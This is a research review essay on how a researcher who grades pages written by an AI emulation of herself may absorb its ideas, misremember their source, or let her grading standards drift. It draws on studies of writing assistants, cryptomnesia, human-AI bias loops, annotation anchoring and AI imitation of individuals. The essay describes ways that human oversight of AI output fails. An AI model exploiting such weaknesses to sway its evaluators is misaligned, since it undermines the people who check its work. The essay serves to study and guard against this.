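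In standard accounts of writing, people begin by searching their memories for something to say. The participants did this too, recalling friends they had made online or things they had read. Then a suggestion appeared, often before they had finished the thought. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one of them said. From then on, many writers asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought about social media.

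A suggested sentence easily passes if the writer only checks whether they agree with it, because people can agree with far more claims than they would have thought of. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media. The assistant kept suggesting harms such as fake news and harassment, and the participant accepted them because they "weren't wrong". Writers then reworded the text and added examples from their own lives, but they usually kept the suggestion's main idea. Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*.

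The writers felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion. One was sure that the assistant had no influence because some of its suggestions never made it into the essay. But writers who can reject every suggestion still don't control which ideas the assistant suggests. People who disliked the suggestions sometimes spent their essays arguing against them, so they still wrote about the assistant's topics.

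Marit marks each page twice, once for whether she would have written it and once for whether she would put her name to it. The interviews suggest that the second answer could easily influence the first. A page may contain nothing she disagrees with and still make a point she would never have thought of. To notice this, she has to think of what she would have said instead, which takes more effort than agreeing.

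Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Because it uses the same data, their analysis helps explain that experiment's result but doesn't independently confirm it. On average, writers with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because reading and judging suggestions took up most of the time they saved on typing.

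Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the text into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness, and contact with friends and family. When a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. Some of that increase came from suggestions the writers accepted, but the odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves. If a topic would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, these odds would raise that to about 50% for the whole essay and 29% for the writer's own words.

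Both figures are probably too high as estimates of the assistant's influence. The assistant continued whatever people had typed, so someone who began with addiction would tend to get suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not strictly establish cause. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because people got the friendly or the hostile assistant at random. People with the hostile one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, but this comparison includes the suggested text they accepted. So there is good evidence that the assistant changed the topics of the essays, but weaker evidence that it changed what people wrote in their own words.

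People who wrote with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. In the example from the first section, Marit's emulation regularly underrates one way that a safety test can fail. It could do this without saying anything false, by rarely mentioning the problem. Marit would then read page after page that she agrees with, and little would prompt her to think about what they leave out.

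### Whose idea was it?

If Marit remembers one of the emulation's ideas as her own, she won't know to treat it with suspicion.

Psychologists have studied this mistake for decades as *cryptomnesia*, or unconscious plagiarism. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of the research, defines it as claiming another person's idea without remembering having come across it before. In the usual experiment, people in a group take turns coming up with ideas. Later, each person tries to list only their own.

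*When elaboration leads to appropriation* (Stark, Perfect and Newstead, 2005) added a step between the group session and the recall test. Participants listened to a quarter of the ideas again, imagined and rated another quarter, thought of improvements to another, and did nothing with the rest. A week later they tried to recall their own ideas. Improving other people's ideas made participants claim significantly more of them as their own, while imagining them did not. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment that offered money for avoiding the mistake, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

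Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, repeated this in two small experiments, with 27 students in one and 29 in the other. In the first, groups of four thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each student then took some of the ideas and wrote three improvements to each. Of the ideas students later listed as their own, someone else had come up with 15.6% of those they had done nothing further with and about 36% of those they had improved. In the second experiment, where students suggested ways to improve their university and city, the shares were about 27% and about 41%, respectively.

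These shares make the mistake look more common than it was. For each treatment, a student in a full group saw 12 ideas from the other three members. In the first experiment, students claimed as their own an average of 0.26 of the untouched ideas (roughly 2%) and about 1.4 of the improved ones (roughly 11%). Students therefore didn't claim most of the ideas they improved, but they had improved each one only once. Perfect and Stark cite their earlier study in which improving ideas twice led to up to 13 times as many false claims, and another in which the effect grew with a longer delay. Marit gets a new question in each round, but an emulation that favours a certain kind of argument will keep giving her examples of it to rewrite.

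The leading explanation is *source monitoring*. People rarely store a record of where an idea came from, so they infer its origin from what the memory is like. They tend to remember some of the effort if they thought of the idea themselves, and may remember a voice if they heard it. Improving someone else's idea adds a memory of effort, which becomes the main clue to the idea's origin if the memory of the voice fades.

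Perfect and Stark ruled out several other explanations. The extra detail in an improved idea isn't responsible, because people who imagined ideas that *someone else* had improved did not claim them more often. The idea's apparent quality isn't responsible either, because telling people that judges had rated an idea highly didn't affect whether they claimed it. In the 2012 experiments, each student improved some ideas for their own use and others for someone over 65, and the intended user didn't affect whether they claimed an idea.

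This suggests a drawback of blind review. If nobody tells Marit which pages the emulation wrote, she has no voice or name to remember along with the idea, and so lacks a clue that could later help her recognize that it wasn't hers.

In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016), people worked in pairs and later recalled either their own ideas or their partner's. They made mistakes in both directions, but more often listed their own ideas as their partner's than the reverse. An earlier study discussed in the paper found the same pattern for ideas people had left untouched, but the opposite for ideas they had improved. So the tendency to claim others' ideas seems to come from working on them, and Marit might also attribute some of her own habits to the emulation.

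Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, ran a similar test with a chatbot. Their 184 participants came up with short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each. The chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. When participants used it, they had to paste in its words and could edit them only by deleting. About a week later, without warning, they saw the sentences again, mixed with others they hadn't seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

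| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written their own sentence about the AI's idea, they were right only 37.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. They usually claimed the idea as their own. Their confidence in these cases averaged 80 out of 100, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

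The test probably made this mistake easier. Participants saw the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% of them mentioned using style to judge where things came from. Someone who recognises a sentence as her own may reasonably guess that the idea was hers too. People might do better with a fuller record of the session, but Marit's rewritten pages would mislead her in the same way, because they put the emulation's idea in her own words. Earlier work found that people rate AI drafts they have edited as fully representative of their style, and these results suggest that they also lose track of who supplied the ideas.

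The evidence that people absorb an AI's views comes from the autocomplete experiments. The memory experiments show how Marit could fail to notice an absorbed idea, but they don't show that people believe the ideas whose source they forget. A participant could forget that a chatbot had suggested eco-friendly materials and think no better of the suggestion.

One of Perfect and Stark's results is less reassuring for Marit than it looks. When they asked their students for *new* ideas, those who had improved an old idea were no more likely to repeat it. Marit's next page is also new work, but the students were trying to avoid anything from the first session, and having improved an idea helped them recognise it as old. Marit isn't trying to avoid old ideas, so if she mistakes one of the emulation's arguments for her own, she has good reason to use it again.

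### Would an expert be harder to move?

Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views about it. They note that, according to self-perception theory, people infer their opinions from their own behaviour when they don't already hold firm ones. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to someone who knows her subject.

The death penalty and fracking are a better test, because many Americans had made up their minds about them long before the experiment, and their opinions moved anyway. But none of these experiments tested experts on technical questions they had worked on for years. If Marit has published on lie detectors for AI models, she knows the usual objections and can spot a bad argument that would seem reasonable to an online volunteer. She would probably keep the positions she has defended in print. But each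 round gives her a question she has never considered, and there she may respond more like the volunteers.

She would also take more care. In the 2023 experiment, people who spent less than 160 seconds on their posts were the most affected. On a scale from −1 to 1, their posts leaned toward the assistant's side by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. The slower writers may have differed in other ways, and the scores measure what people wrote, not what they believed afterwards. Still, the difference suggests that careful work reduces the influence without removing it.

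The assistants in these experiments were far more one-sided than an emulation would be. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made theirs extreme, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported its assigned side. Marit's emulation would be meant to reproduce her views, so it would push her only where it got them wrong. Much of the effect might cancel out if those errors pushed her in different directions on different questions, but not if the error was consistent, and she would meet a consistent error again in later rounds.

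The autocomplete experiments measured opinions soon after a single essay. Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks, or whether repeated exposure would add to it. Confusion about who came up with an idea is easier to detect after a delay. Perfect and Stark found it about a week later, as did Zindulka and colleagues. So even if a shift in Marit's opinion faded between rounds, she might still remember the argument that caused it as her own.

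## Does repeated exposure change how people judge?

Marit could pick up the emulation's phrases, and even some of its opinions, and still judge it well. An editor whose prose has grown wordy can often still cut other people's. It would be worse if her standards changed for marking a page as something she would have written or would put her name to.

The emulation's score depends on the researcher's own verdict, so if she lowers her standard, the score rises even if the emulation is no better. The change is also hard to spot. A colleague could find a new habit in her prose by comparing old pages with new ones, but the only record of a lower standard is that she passes work she would once have failed.

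A judge can change in two ways. She can lower her standard, so that borderline pages start to pass, or she can get worse at telling good pages from bad ones. Either change could let the emulation's mistakes through.

### Learning a bias from an AI

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closest to building the loop that worries us here. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total, and the main one worked like this:

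1. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and answered whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. People answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers. It then classified 65% of a new set of arrays as more sad, though again only half of them were.
3. Fifty new people judged 150 arrays alone, and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more in six blocks. For each array they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own.

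When the network's answer differed from theirs, people switched to it about a third of the time, which could be mere deference. The change in their *first* answers is more important, because they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that array and so had nothing to copy. These first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block and 61.4% in the last. Within one session, people had moved about three quarters of the way from their own rate to the network's.

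The network exaggerated the slight bias in its training data because the data were noisy. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training it on other labels. When they gave it correct labels and switched 3% of them toward "more sad", it reproduced a bias of 3 percentage points. When they gave it random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. The faces didn't help predict the random labels, so the more common label was always the better guess. Marit's marks on hard questions will be noisy too, so an emulation trained on them might exaggerate a slight bias of hers. The risk should be smaller if the emulation varies its answers instead of always giving the most likely one.

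Glickman and Sharot also ran the third stage with other people's answers in place of the network's, and with the labels swapped:

| Whose answers participants saw | Whose answers they thought they saw | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's | AI's | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| Network's | A person's | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
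| People's | AI's | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| People's | A person's | 51.5% on average | No clear trend | 11% |

The network's answers were more biased than people's, which gave participants more bias to learn. They also learned more readily from something they believed was an AI, perhaps because they expected it to be better at the task than they were. Nobody told them the right answers, so learning from it was reasonable. Marit has less reason to defer to her emulation, because it is supposed to match her and is wrong by definition wherever it doesn't. But under blind review she doesn't know which pages are the emulation's, so she can't discount them for that reason.

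One group of people trained the network and another used it, and nobody retrained it on the answers of users whose judgments had shifted. The experiment therefore shows both halves of a feedback loop, but in different people. Marit would both influence the emulation and be influenced by it, so a bias she picked up in one round could enter the emulation in the next.

In a second experiment, the same kind of learning could also make people more accurate. 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots was drifting to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm's estimates were about 25 points too high on average. After people worked with it, their own estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7. Another algorithm was always right, and working with it cut people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In follow-ups where each person worked with only one algorithm,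 both effects were larger and grew from block to block. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had influenced them equally. If the same holds for Marit, she can't rely on her own sense of what she has learned from the emulation.

The shift in the main dot experiment was less than a tenth of the algorithm's bias. The shift in the face experiment looks far larger, partly because people had to choose between two answers. When many faces are close to the line between the two answers, a slight change in how sad they seem can flip a lot of answers. The same can happen with Marit's ticks and crosses, particularly once the emulation is good enough that most of its pages are nearly right.

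People can also change their judgments without receiving advice. In a third experiment, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards they chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%, while people who had looked at abstract patterns showed no rise. Looking at the pictures is closer to Marit merely reading the emulation's pages.

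Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these shifts last. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments on a simulated medical diagnosis in which AI help was later withdrawn. People sorted images by a clear visual rule, which they could apply well alone, and some had help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Those people kept making more errors after the help stopped, including on images they had not seen before. In two of the experiments, the errors were concentrated on one kind of image, so carelessness alone does not explain them. This is evidence that people keep applying a standard they picked up from an AI, though only for a simple task they had just learned.

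This may happen to professionals too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians intuitively learned the model's criteria and adopted them. One case can't rule out other reasons for the change, but Marit's work would be similar, since she has to learn how the emulation reaches its conclusions to correct it.

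### Correcting a machine's labels

AI researchers often need people to label text so they can test whether a model labels it correctly. To save time, they may show people the model's labels and ask them to fix the mistakes. This has the same weakness as Marit's review, because the model influences the standard researchers use to score it.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers to measure how AI suggestions affect people's judgments. The main task was to label 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. When people worked without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. The figure rose to between 81% and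 87% when people saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them.

The model's score also rose when people could see its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The same set of GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels people chose alone and 0.79 against those they chose with the suggestions in view. The suggestions also changed what the labelled data appeared to show. Working alone, people found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, but with suggestions they found 19.

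People who saw suggestions did not work faster, but they were more confident that they had understood the task, and they may have been right. Reading a quote with 20 possible labels in mind is hard, people working without suggestions agreed with each other only moderately, and some suggestions may have helped people notice labels they had missed. If so, 0.47 was too low, and part of the rise was a correction.

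*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used a design that deals with this objection, and its reviewers were much better trained. They were five students with a background in linguistics who had spent two months learning to mark up the grammar of sentences and five more months doing it. The researchers made three answer keys for 360 sentences. For one key, a student marked up each sentence from scratch and another student reviewed the result. For each of the other two, students reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. Nobody told the reviewers where the markup came from.

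Two parsers each got about 82% of words correct when scored against a key that people had made from scratch. Against a key that students made by correcting the first parser's output, the first parser scored 89% and the second 85%. Against a key made by correcting the second parser's output, the second scored 88% and the first 84%. Each parser therefore did better than the other on the key made from its own output, which should not have happened if the students had only been moving toward the truth.

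Some of this may be harmless, because a sentence can have two acceptable analyses and a reviewer may leave either unchanged. Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student judge the disagreements without knowing where each analysis came from. When a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one parser produced, the judges preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had produced it, the judges were much closer to evenly split. So the reviewers approved a fair number of acceptable alternatives, but also real mistakes.

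A good starting draft limits the harm. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) found that annotators who started from the output of a highly accurate parser worked faster and more consistently, with no loss of quality. Consistency is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds, because two people who correct the same draft will agree wherever both leave it unchanged. As an emulation improves, Marit will have fewer errors to miss, but the remaining ones are likely to be those she finds hardest to see.

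Scepticism doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from an AI's influence. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), analysts who listed topics with a language model's help at first questioned its labels as too general. The labels still influenced them, and according to Schroeder and colleagues, analysts who saw the model's topics produced different lists from those who did not. An AI can reverse people's existing leanings as well as strengthen them. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), Allan, Azcona and colleagues asked 782 people to pick character traits for strangers based on their faces. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before, and recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias.

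All of these studies measured people's judgments while they could see the AI's answer. They don't show that the annotators had changed, and the same students might have annotated the next sentence as well as before without an AI answer. But Marit also gives her verdicts while looking at the emulation's page, so she could score it too generously in the first round, before repeated exposure could have changed how she judges.

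### Standards that move during grading

Judges can also change their standards in response to what they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners build automatic tests for a language model's output. The model was asked to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each one. The practitioners chose criteria for a good answer, marked answers with a thumbs up or down, and talked through their thinking for up to 40 minutes.

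Five of the nine practitioners wanted to change their criteria as they went. Some changes added a rule against a new kind of bad answer they had seen. Others fitted the rules to the model's answers. Two people first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing answers that mixed proper nouns with other words, both wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. Another said of one criterion, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, and conclude that the practitioners' standards depended partly on the outputs they were supposed to measure.

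Additions of this kind would make Marit a better judge, since she would catch a fault she had overlooked. Moving from "all" to "most" is more worrying because, although it may be a sensible correction to a rule that was too strict, she may also have got used to the fault.

The study is small, and its result may only show that the practitioners were still working out what they wanted. They had just made up their criteria, for a task that most of them had not chosen. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, and compare the process to a court refining the law as new cases come in, but nobody graded for long enough to test this. After years of judging arguments in her field, Marit should have firmer standards than the practitioners did, except perhaps on new kinds of question.

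People can also change their verdicts without changing their standards. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. After each step, people moved a slider between punishment (−50) and reward (+50). The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two attempts, one group saw the dog walk straight through the forbidden squares, another saw it take a safe detour, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third attempt, every group saw it take the safe detour.

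People judged the same first step of that detour very differently. If the dog had been bad before, they gave it an average of +9.8. If it had already been taking the detour, they gave it −18.3, and if it had been taking the best route, −10.8. MacGlashan and colleagues see this as sensible teaching, because a trainer rewards improvement and then stops rewarding it once it is routine. They model the feedback with the *advantage function*,

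*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is how well things should go if the learner takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *V*(*s*) is how well they should go if it behaves as usual. As the learner comes to take action *a* every time, *V* approaches *Q* and the feedback falls to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) builds on this approach, and also treats feedback as a comment on the learner's recent behaviour.

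If Marit graded like this, she would give a page of the same quality a lower mark as the emulation improved. Absorption would have the opposite effect, so the two could partly cancel out, and her scores could stay steady while her standards changed. She is less likely to grade this way than the dog trainers were, because they were trying to teach, while she has to answer a fixed question about whether she would have written the page. If the blinding works, she also doesn't know which pages show the emulation's progress. The danger is greater if the engineers ask her to rate pages from poor to excellent, because she then has to choose her own point of comparison.

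### Doctors without their AI

The evidence so far concerns where people set their threshold for judging. They might also become less able to tell cases apart. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool was on some days and off others, so the researchers could measure how doctors did without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three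 months after.

AI may not have caused the drop, though it is large for such experienced people. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload might explain the result. The mix of patients may also have changed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. Detection fell most in the two centres where it had been highest, which can happen by chance alone when an unusually good period ends.

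The study also found that doctors using the tool detected adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. But if the tool helps at all, detection with it should have gone up, so something else may have been lowering detection both with and without the tool.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI. A later Norwegian trial makes the loss look less likely to last. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before, during and after their use of an AI tool, across 5,013 colonoscopies. The rate for the six experienced doctors was 28.3% before they had the tool, 26.7%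 while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. Three of the six did worse at the end than at the start, and three did better. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the tool, and showed no clear gain or loss after it was removed.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill may therefore fade after people stop using AI. Marit is more like the Polish doctors, because she writes and judges alone between batches of the emulation's pages.

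Even if the Polish result is right, it doesn't show absorption, because nobody showed that the doctors who found less had come to see bowels the way the AI did. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Something similar could happen to Marit if she lets the emulation think of the objections and then checks its list. She would get out of practice at finding what the list leaves out, and would pass more incomplete pages without any change in her beliefs.

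### From faces to arguments

The perceptual experiments are a poor guide to how Marit checks arguments. People judge a crowd of faces at a glance and can't say much about why, and those in the experiments saw the faces for only half a second. Marit can take an argument apart and return to it the next day. If a page assumes what it sets out to prove, she can point to the sentence where it does so, and that sentence will still be there after she has read a hundred more pages. The grammar study is a better guide because it involved trained people, explicit rules and as much time as they needed. They still approved mistakes, but the study shows only that people miss errors in a draft, not that they come to regard the errors as correct.

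But many judgments in conceptual research are matters of degree. Suppose the emulation's page about the lie detector gives one sentence to the risk that the model merely learns which lies the detector misses. The sentence is true and the page contains no bad step. Marit has to decide, without an answer key, whether one sentence is enough for a risk of that size. This is much more like deciding whether twelve faces are sad on balance, and a judge who has read fifty earlier pages that treat the risk briefly may well have a different sense of what is enough.

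Writing assistants have shifted people's attitudes, which makes this more plausible because it shows that people can be swayed on contested questions as well as on faces and dots. But none of these experiments tested whether reviewing many weak arguments makes people more willing to accept the next one. The AIs in them also tended to repeat the same bias, across hundreds of nearly identical items in the face task. Marit's questions vary much more, which should make a bias harder for her to learn.

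Marit would most likely keep rejecting pages with plain errors. If her standards shifted, they would probably shift on how serious an objection is, how much evidence a claim needs and which risks a page can leave out. The developers need her most for these judgments because they have no other way to test them.

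## Would people absorb an imitation of themselves more or less than a generic AI?

The AIs in these experiments were either generic or deliberately one-sided, whereas Marit's developers want her emulation to write what she would have written. If they succeeded completely, she would absorb nothing from its writing, however much she read, because none of it would be foreign to her.

The emulation won't match Marit completely, and a small remaining difference isn't obviously safer than a large one. Let *g* be the gap between the emulation's page and the page Marit would have written, and let *a* be the share of that gap she takes on. Her shift is *a* × *g*. If *a* is constant, halving the gap halves the shift. But *a* may well rise as the gap shrinks, because she is less likely to notice a small difference or object to it. Suppose a generic chatbot is 10 units away from her and she takes on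 1% of the gap, which shifts her by 0.1 units. An emulation 3 units away would shift her by 0.15 units if she took on 5%.

Those numbers are invented, and the evidence from the earlier experiments is mixed. Jakesch and colleagues found that people were a third as likely to notice an assistant's bias when they agreed with it, which suggests that *a* rises as the gap shrinks. But the people who judged crowds of faces moved further toward a network with a strong bias than toward human answers with a slight one, so a larger gap can still move people further. If a page reads like a bad parody of Marit, she may write less like it afterwards than she did before, which would make the share negative.

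So it matters how large the gap is now, what it consists of, and how people treat an AI that resembles them.

### How well can an AI imitate one person's voice?

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested an imitation of a particular person with the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with two unnamed players, the target and an impersonator, and then guesses which is the target. The players know one another and have to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

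The system imitated the paper's lead author, who supplied ten years of chats (434,085 messages, counting both sides), a personality test, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, software looked up 50 relevant excerpts from the chats and added them to a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. In ten rounds, the system and one of the author's friends each posed as him, and another friend picked the system as the real author 7 times. In another 20 rounds, the author himself played against the system, and his friends correctly picked him 13 times.

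Neither result differs significantly from guessing (*p* = 0.34 and 0.26). The 95% confidence interval for the second runs from 43% to 82%, so his friends may have been unable to tell him from the system or fairly good at it. The game is also not very sensitive, since interrogators found the target in only 17 of 30 rounds when groups of three friends played it without any AI. If people can hardly tell one friend from another after discussing an elephant for ten minutes, their failure to spot a machine doesn't show that the machine is a close copy.

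The friends' comments are more useful than the score. Several noticed that the system overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with the same greeting, and used one of his catchphrases at the start of a conversation, though he tends to use it at the end. It also didn't challenge things he would have challenged. When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't reply, and the friend commented that the real author "would've pushed back". This may be partly because the prompt told the model to stay on topic.

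If Marit's emulation has the same fault, it will exaggerate some of her habits, and she could absorb the exaggeration. She might hedge a little more each month, or use her favourite distinction a little sooner, and feel that she was only being herself.

Written work gives a less flattering picture of the technology. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three product reviews by one person and asked for a new review of a different kind of product in that person's style. They did this for 100 reviewers, whom they had chosen because their style varied little. Software that recognises authors then measured how far each imitation was from its target:

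| Texts compared | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Two reviews by one of the 100 chosen people | 0.13 |
| Two reviews by the same person, any reviewer | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro's imitation and its target | 0.30 |
| Two reviews by different people | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus's imitation and its target | 0.38 |
| GPT 5.2's imitation and its target | 0.45 |

Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as a success if its distance from the target was below 0.26, the value that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 29% of the time with a simple prompt and 36% with a detailed one. The other five models succeeded 0% to 3% of the time, and their imitations were on average further from the target than two different people's reviews are from each other.

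Much of Gemini's success came from copying. Under the simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples. Under the detailed prompt, which told it not to copy, they contained 690. The reviewers themselves repeated only 58 sentences between one half of their reviews and the other. Marit can't pick up anything foreign from a sentence the emulation copied from her old papers, but the copying makes the emulation look more like her than it is.

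The rest of the gap was systematic. A classifier correctly identified whether a review came from a person or from one of the six models, and which model, about 87% of the time. So each model kept a recognisable style even when it was meant to be writing as 100 different people. This is a problem for Marit, because a model's style will be much the same on every page she reads.

The control group in an earlier study makes its results less encouraging than they first seem. For each of 400 ordinary authors, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five samples of the person's writing and a summary of a text that person had written, and asked them to write the text. A program trained to tell whether two texts share an author then compared the result with the real text. It judged that the same person wrote both for about 95–97% of the news articles and emails,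 50–66% of the Reddit posts and only 17–21% of the blog posts.

But some models also wrote from the summary alone, without samples. GPT-4o's news articles then passed 93% of the time, compared with 95% with samples. Most of that score must have come from the subject matter and the conventions of news writing, since the model knew nothing about the author's style. Samples helped more with emails (85% without, 96% with) and blog posts (8% without, 19% with). Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

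All of these systems imitated people from a prompt, whereas Marit's engineers would train the model further on her writing. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) did this with emails. It used a language model to write an instruction that could have produced each of a person's old emails, then trained a small model to turn the instructions back into the emails. Fewer than 100 emails were enough for a convincing imitation, and readers could match its messages to the right person. Emails are short and fairly formulaic, so this doesn't show that a page of argument would be as easy to imitate. Still, Marit's emulation would probably be better than the prompting studies suggest, and all the models in those studies are at least several months old.

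### Does the imitation share the person's opinions?

A system can sound like Marit without agreeing with her. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of imitating a volunteer who had donated ten years of private messages. Further training on the messages mainly helped a small model match the volunteer's tone in everyday chat. Looking up relevant old messages helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. The best systems did both, but acquaintances still ranked the volunteer's real answers first more often than any imitation's.

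Asked whether they preferred big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones, the volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The model that had only had the further training called it a tough one, said both had their appeal, and asked what the other person thought. This is one example from one volunteer, but this kind of failure would be awkward in a research emulation, because a reader who knows the voice could mistake the noncommittal answer for the person's considered view.

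*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of imitated opinions. It used "digital twins" of real people, which are language models given one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, background, reasoning and economic choices. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, and the researchers compared their answers on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

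The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.20, so on a typical question the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people (0.20 squared). The best version reached 0.23, and newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve on that.

Peng and colleagues also measured how far the answers were from each other, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the question:

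| Answers compared | Average distance |
|---|---|
| The person and the plain model, with no personal information | 0.27 |
| The person and their twin | 0.25 |
| The twin and the plain model | 0.18 |
| The twin and a model that knew only the person's demographics | 0.13 |

The twin was closer to the plain model than to the person it was meant to copy. Peng and colleagues conclude that personal information doesn't move the answers far enough from the model's defaults, and the twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The direction of the movement also seems to be a problem. Personal information moved the answers by 0.18 but brought them only about 0.01 closer to the person's, so movement away from people's real answers almost cancelled out movement toward them. Some of the movement was apparently toward a stereotype based on the person's age, education, politics and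 so on.

People are not perfectly consistent either. In an earlier test, twins of this kind were right 72% of the time, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again. This implies people matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time, and no twin could be expected to do much better.

Consistent errors are the ones that could add up over many pages, and the twins had several. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they copied, found targeted advertising less intrusive, and thought other people fairer and more trustworthy. Peng and colleagues describe a general tendency to see technology as a safe tool under human control. That tendency would be especially bad in an emulation of an alignment researcher, whose job is largely to ask whether this is true of AI.

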